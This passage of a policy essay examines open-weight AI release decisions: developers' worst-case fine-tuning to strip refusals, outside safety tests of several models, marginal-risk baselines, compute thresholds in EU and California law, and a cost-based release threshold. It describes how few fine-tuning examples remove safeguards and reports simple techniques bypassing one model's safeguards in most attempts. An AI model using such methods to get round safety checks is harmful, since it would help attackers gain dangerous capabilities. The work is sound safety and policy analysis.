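OpenAI had also tried to limit how much biology gpt-oss learned in pretraining by filtering out hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had worked, OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on general benchmarks and on biology, so the reduction had no clear effect.

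This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant text. If a fact appears 2,000 times in the training data, halving the data leaves 1,000 appearances, plenty for a model to learn it. Halving would matter mainly for rare facts, such as one that goes from 12 appearances to 6. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. A fairer test would have compared gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data.

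The researchers suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they didn't try this, and they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might improve the model further. Repeating one of O'Brien's roughly $50 runs on gpt-oss would cost more because the model is much larger, but the attacker they assumed has a seven-figure budget and could probably afford it. OpenAI's scores are therefore better understood as a lower limit on what this attacker could achieve.

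### Inkling and what its developer left out

The AI company Thinking Machines ran a narrower study of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The modified models offered no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

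The company describes this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it reports only removing refusals, not training the models to be better at biology or hacking. It also didn't publish scores or the amount of training data, so outsiders can't check how close the comparison was.

Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI covered the same dangerous subjects, and Apollo Research looked for behavior such as scheming and sabotage. None of the four found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether the organizations tested the fine-tuned versions.

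The company argued for releasing Inkling on the grounds that people could already download models at least as strong in these fields, and that defenders already had to deal with them. It accepts that this isn't sufficient by itself, because a model that is no more capable than existing ones can still be easier to misuse. So it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities more accessible.

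For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Users would first get monitored access to the model, then be able to fine-tune it on the provider's computers, and finally get the weights if the evidence supported it. Hosted fine-tuning would let the provider see what people try to do with the model and withdraw access if needed. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this stage to prepare for a release would usually want to leave the training data unrestricted so it can observe realistic misuse. Thinking Machines already offers hosted fine-tuning through its platform Tinker, so it may profit if others adopt this approach.

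### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Outside testers can examine an open-weight model even if its developer publishes little about safety. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity benchmark with it.

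CAISI got a different result on refusals, with GLM-5.2 refusing most of 30 cybersecurity requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model never refused the exploit-development tasks, which had no such openly stated purpose. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like these. If so, the refusal rate depends heavily on how a tester words the request, which is another reason not to base a release decision on it.

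Further training might still raise GLM-5.2's scores on tasks it doesn't refuse. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model made useful progress even on challenges it failed, for example by getting its own code to run or reaching an internal network. Reinforcement learning can reward this partial progress, so worst-case fine-tuning might turn some of these failures into successes, though only a test could show how many.

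### Releases in late 2026

Some developers now delay releasing a model's weights to test it for longer. In August 2026, Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai released the weights after evaluating the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

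The stronger safeguards don't seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful. Even strong refusals probably wouldn't survive fine-tuning, so a delay is more useful for giving defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find than for strengthening its refusals.

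The French developer Mistral took a similar approach with its Large 4 model, which has a trillion weights. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, describes a plan to publish the weights after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral kept training the model during this period, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defense. Tests of the earlier version could therefore have underestimated the capabilities of the released version, especially since many skills used to defend a system also help to attack it.

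Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, offensive cybersecurity and loss of control. According to the report, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this figure is for the unmodified model. For safety, Reflection filtered the pretraining data for duplicates, personal information and sexual or similar content. The company plans to add filters for specific harms in future models, so Beam may have learned more about dangerous biology than a model like O'Brien's.

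It is unclear whether Mistral or Reflection carried out worst-case fine-tuning. Testing with outside experts is valuable, but it can replace such fine-tuning only if the experts can change the weights and have enough time, data and computing power to do it well.

### Judging a model by what it adds

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection all relied at least partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of what people can already obtain. Zhang traces this definition to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. By this standard, even a quite dangerous model can be acceptable to release if equally dangerous models are already available.

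There is a good case for comparing a new model with those already available. Withholding a model does little to stop attackers who can download an equally useful one, and it denies researchers and businesses the benefits of open weights. Comparing models is also easier than estimating total harm, because a developer can run the same benchmark on both models, but nobody can tell from a score how many attacks will follow.

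The comparison still depends on which models count as available. OpenAI included o3, a closed model, reasoning that attackers might get around its safeguards or split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. But a provider can monitor a closed model and cut off its users, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. A developer who counts every closed model as available could therefore justify releasing weights that give attackers much more freedom. Zhang warns that developers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

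Small increases can also add up. Suppose each new model is two points better at a dangerous task than the best one already available, and the test has a margin of error of three points. Every developer can honestly report no clear difference, yet after ten releases the best available model has improved by 20 points. This is realistic, because the margins of error in some of OpenAI's tests were several percentage points wide. OpenAI's researchers raise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

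A single incautious release can also raise the baseline sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to build cyberattacks. Within five months, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, as also having strong abilities of this kind. A developer who uses GLM-5.3 as the baseline can meet the same standard with a far more capable model than OpenAI could have released in 2025. Reflection's definition of "Limited" has this weakness because it compares a model with similar open-weight ones.

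Closed models are also raising the baseline, and open models now lag them by less. AISI put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

An absolute limit would stop this gradual climb. For example, developers could agree not to release the weights of any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, regardless of what else is available. But once one developer breaks the limit, each of the others can argue that holding back does no good, and if they all accept that argument, the limit no longer restrains anyone. An absolute limit is therefore most useful before the first model crosses it. A comparison with existing models can catch a sudden jump past that point, but it can easily miss a series of small steps.

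### Ability and the amount of data

No developer is known to have published results showing how a model's dangerous ability rises with the amount of fine-tuning data. OpenAI's researchers plot some biology scores against training steps. But steps are a poor measure of the amount of data in reinforcement learning, because the model can practice the same problem many times, as Wang's model did. OpenAI gives the number of cybersecurity challenges it used for training but no comparable total for biology.

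A developer could measure how much data it takes to unlock a capability by repeating the fine-tuning with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. A score that leveled off after ten examples would suggest that the model already had the ability, while one still rising at 10,000 would suggest that the reported worst case was too low.

Each dataset size requires a separate training run, which is expensive for a large model, and attackers might learn from the results how much data to collect. OpenAI published only a general description of its methods, partly to avoid helping attackers. A developer with the same concern could give the full results to a government testing body and publish only whether the score leveled off as the data increased.

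These measurements would also make comparisons of marginal risk more accurate. Suppose two models reach the same score after worst-case fine-tuning, but one needs 100 specialist examples and the other needs 10,000. Comparing only their final scores would treat them as equally dangerous, although far more people could collect 100 examples than 10,000.

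## What release and modification thresholds count

Regulators have to decide which models need extra scrutiny before release and when someone who changes a released model becomes responsible for the result. Most of the main rules base these decisions on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Some use tests of what a model can do, and none uses the amount of fine-tuning data.

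### What current rules measure

The European Union's AI Act covers both questions. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce its dangers. The Commission can also place models below that level in this category because of their capabilities.

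Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Its guidelines aren't binding, but it bases its enforcement on them, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

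The 10²⁵ figure is becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including any fine-tuning the developer does later. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They decide for themselves how much they can modify a model before they must publish a new report.

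The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't qualify for the exemption by pointing to another company's open-weight model, which is a common way to argue that a release adds little marginal risk.

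The US federal government measures capability instead of compute. The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers.

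The order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that knew a lot of dangerous biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't specify whether testers should fine-tune a model first, and fine-tuning could change the result considerably.

Developers' own frameworks also mostly base thresholds on tested capability, as with OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, but each company sets its own thresholds. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contrasts two releases from that year. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't show that R1 was equally useful for making weapons, but no common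 standard required DeepSeek to check.

### The biology attack in operations

A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. We can use this figure to compare the compute in O'Brien's attempt to teach filtered models biology with the European threshold. The last row shows how much compute O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model would need for one pass through the 340 examples that removed GPT-4's refusals.

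| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 183 billion | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 33% |
| Biology fine-tuning | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.055% |
| Removing refusals | 87,743 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.000016% |

The biology attack was about 600 times too small to reach the threshold, and removing refusals would be about 2 million times too small. (O'Brien's model took less than 10²³ operations to pretrain, so the guidelines probably wouldn't treat it as general-purpose at all. The example only shows the proportions.)

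The number of parameters is the same in every row, so it cancels out and the one-third test compares only tokens. The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. But this also means that the more text a developer uses in pretraining, the more a modifier can use without becoming a provider. If O'Brien's model had been pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the same attack would have been about 16,000 times too small to reach the threshold, although the model would probably have been more capable to begin with.

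The threshold is also expensive to reach. Maiwald estimates about $50 for one of O'Brien's runs. At the same price per operation, a third of the model's pretraining would cost roughly $30,000, and a third of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $13 million. The larger cost exceeds the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker when it tested gpt-oss, so even that attacker might never count as a provider.

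Compute is also a poor measure of what fine-tuning achieves. Wang's model generated about 1.6 million answers to a single mathematics problem. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, training on them took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than the biology attack. A compute threshold would put both runs in the same category, although the biology attack tried to teach a dangerous subject and Wang's run used a harmless problem that the model could already nearly solve.

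### What the one-third test is for

The one-third test allocates legal duties. A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document the modification and summarize the new training data, and also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model was classified as posing systemic risk. A modification that large probably uses a lot of new data, so the test is a reasonable way to allocate these duties. It wasn't designed to detect restored hazards, so the biology attack falling far below the threshold doesn't show that the test has failed. But a modification below the threshold can still change how dangerous a model is.

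Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. It would have to fall by a factor of about 2 million to cover the removal of refusals, and it would then apply to nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. Someone who made a model dangerous on purpose would also be unlikely to file the paperwork.

It is less clear who is responsible for the smaller modifications. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, finds no answer in the Act or the guidelines but interprets them as implying that the original provider remains responsible. The Commission's reasoning gives this some support. The Commission makes those who make large modifications responsible for systemic risk partly because the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such changes would affect that risk. This suggests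 that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes. Providers must also assess systemic risk throughout a model's life.

If that reading is right, a company that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model should consider what someone could do by training the model on ten harmful examples or 305 million tokens of biology data. The obvious way to find out would be for the company to do worst-case fine-tuning itself.

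Responsibility may also depend on who controls the model. The guidelines mention control over the weights as an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's service. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a separate FAQ from the Commission's AI Office also includes operational control as a factor.

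Under the guidelines, a provider can't avoid systemic-risk status by pointing to its safeguards, which makes sense for open-weight models when fine-tuning on a few examples can remove them. But capabilities count as "high-impact" only relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the bar rises over time. A model that can help someone make a weapon could fall below it as better models come out, even though the model is no safer than before.

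### Releasing models in stages

The Centre for Future Generations proposes making a model more open only as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models' weights could still be public. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights, through an application process like the one for medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox" without obtaining its weights. The think tank accepts that some models might never be safe enough to release.

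The release threshold depends on what counts as demonstrating safety. The proposal describes TAR and unlearning as promising but early-stage safeguards, and fine-tuning has since defeated both in many tests. A developer would have better grounds for public release if the model still could not do the dangerous task after a serious attempt to teach it.

Restricted downloads can also leak. If 1,000 researchers have the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. After a leak, the model is effectively public. License terms don't prevent misuse either. Meta's license prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. These risks support Thinking Machines' proposal to offer hosted access first.

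European law may slightly discourage these intermediate stages. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but only if users may redistribute the weights, which a developer restricting downloads would have to forbid. This matters little for the most capable models, because those with systemic risk don't get the exemption anyway.

Staged release works only before a model is published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help afterward, but only at the right chokepoints.

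### A threshold based on the cost of a capability

A release rule could instead use the lowest cost at which someone could give the model a dangerous capability. For a score τ that marks the dangerous level,

C(τ) = lowest total cost of data, expertise and computing that raises the model's score to τ.

A regulator might, for example, prohibit a model's public release if C(τ) is below $1 million, where τ is the level at which the model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. If the model already reaches that level as released, C(τ) is zero.

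Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 examples, and an expert paid $100 an hour takes an hour to write each one. The attacker also pays an engineer $50,000 and does 40 training runs at $50 each. The total cost is $252,000, and a compute threshold would reflect only the spending on compute, which is less than 1% of that.

The rule should state how many examples the attack takes and who could produce them, as well as what the attack costs, because a rich attacker may still be unable to find an expert willing to help. Two thousand examples that anyone could copy from public papers are a much weaker barrier than 200 that require unpublished laboratory experience.

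A developer could estimate the cost by fine-tuning the model on larger and larger datasets until its score reaches τ. This estimate will usually be too high, because a cheaper attack might also have worked, so a cautious regulator could divide it by ten. The regulator would also have to allow for falling costs. If the cost halves every year, a model that costs $1 million to make dangerous at release will cost less than $100,000 after about three years and four months.

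Measuring how much training data it takes to unlock a dangerous capability can mean building the dangerous model. A developer could instead filter a harmless subject of similar size out of pretraining and measure how much data it takes to teach the model that subject. This would show roughly how durable the filter is, though a model might find it easier to work out the missing parts of one subject than the other.

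Developers would have an incentive to make the cost look high. They could use poor data, train for too short a time or try only a learning rate at which the safeguard holds. They could also harden the model against the particular attack named in the rule, or choose a test on which scores are hard to raise. To prevent this, outside testers could choose the attacks after the developer had finalized the weights. A regulator could also pay vetted teams to compete to find cheaper attacks, which would work well because a single success would prove that the claimed cost is too high.

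SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027. The criteria it must consider include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on training compute does well on the first two. A threshold based on how much training data it takes to unlock a capability does badly on both, because nobody can measure that amount until the model exists, and measuring it takes many training runs. But that amount is more relevant to deciding whether to release a model, and if the model is open-weight, outsiders can check it by trying to unlock the capability themselves.

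Compute or a quick capability test could therefore determine which models undergo the cost test, and the cost test could determine which of those are released. A compute threshold alone would miss some dangerous models. The California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law's revenue test would also miss some dangerous models, because the size of the company that made a model doesn't matter to an attacker.

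### The case for releasing weights

A threshold that is too strict also does harm. Open weights let researchers study models directly, let businesses adapt them, and give countries without leading AI companies access to advanced systems. These benefits are hard to measure. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run, but says there are few studies of open-weight models themselves.

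The benefits for safety research are clearer. Hossain and Rosati had the weights of the protected models, so they could show that published defenses fail. If developers alone could run such tests, the early claims about TAR might have stood for much longer.

Developers can release a withheld model later but can't recall it once it's out, which favors caution when the evidence is unclear. But this argument applies to every new model, so on its own it would justify withholding all of them. Expensive tests would also burden small developers most, and could leave open release to the few companies that can afford the testing. Public testing bodies could reduce that burden by running the tests.

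U.S. law may rule out the broadest restrictions. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether constitutional free-speech protection covers model weights, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends designing any licensing system as if it might. A rule limited to models that testers have made dangerous with few resources would probably be easier to defend in court than one covering every model above a certain size.
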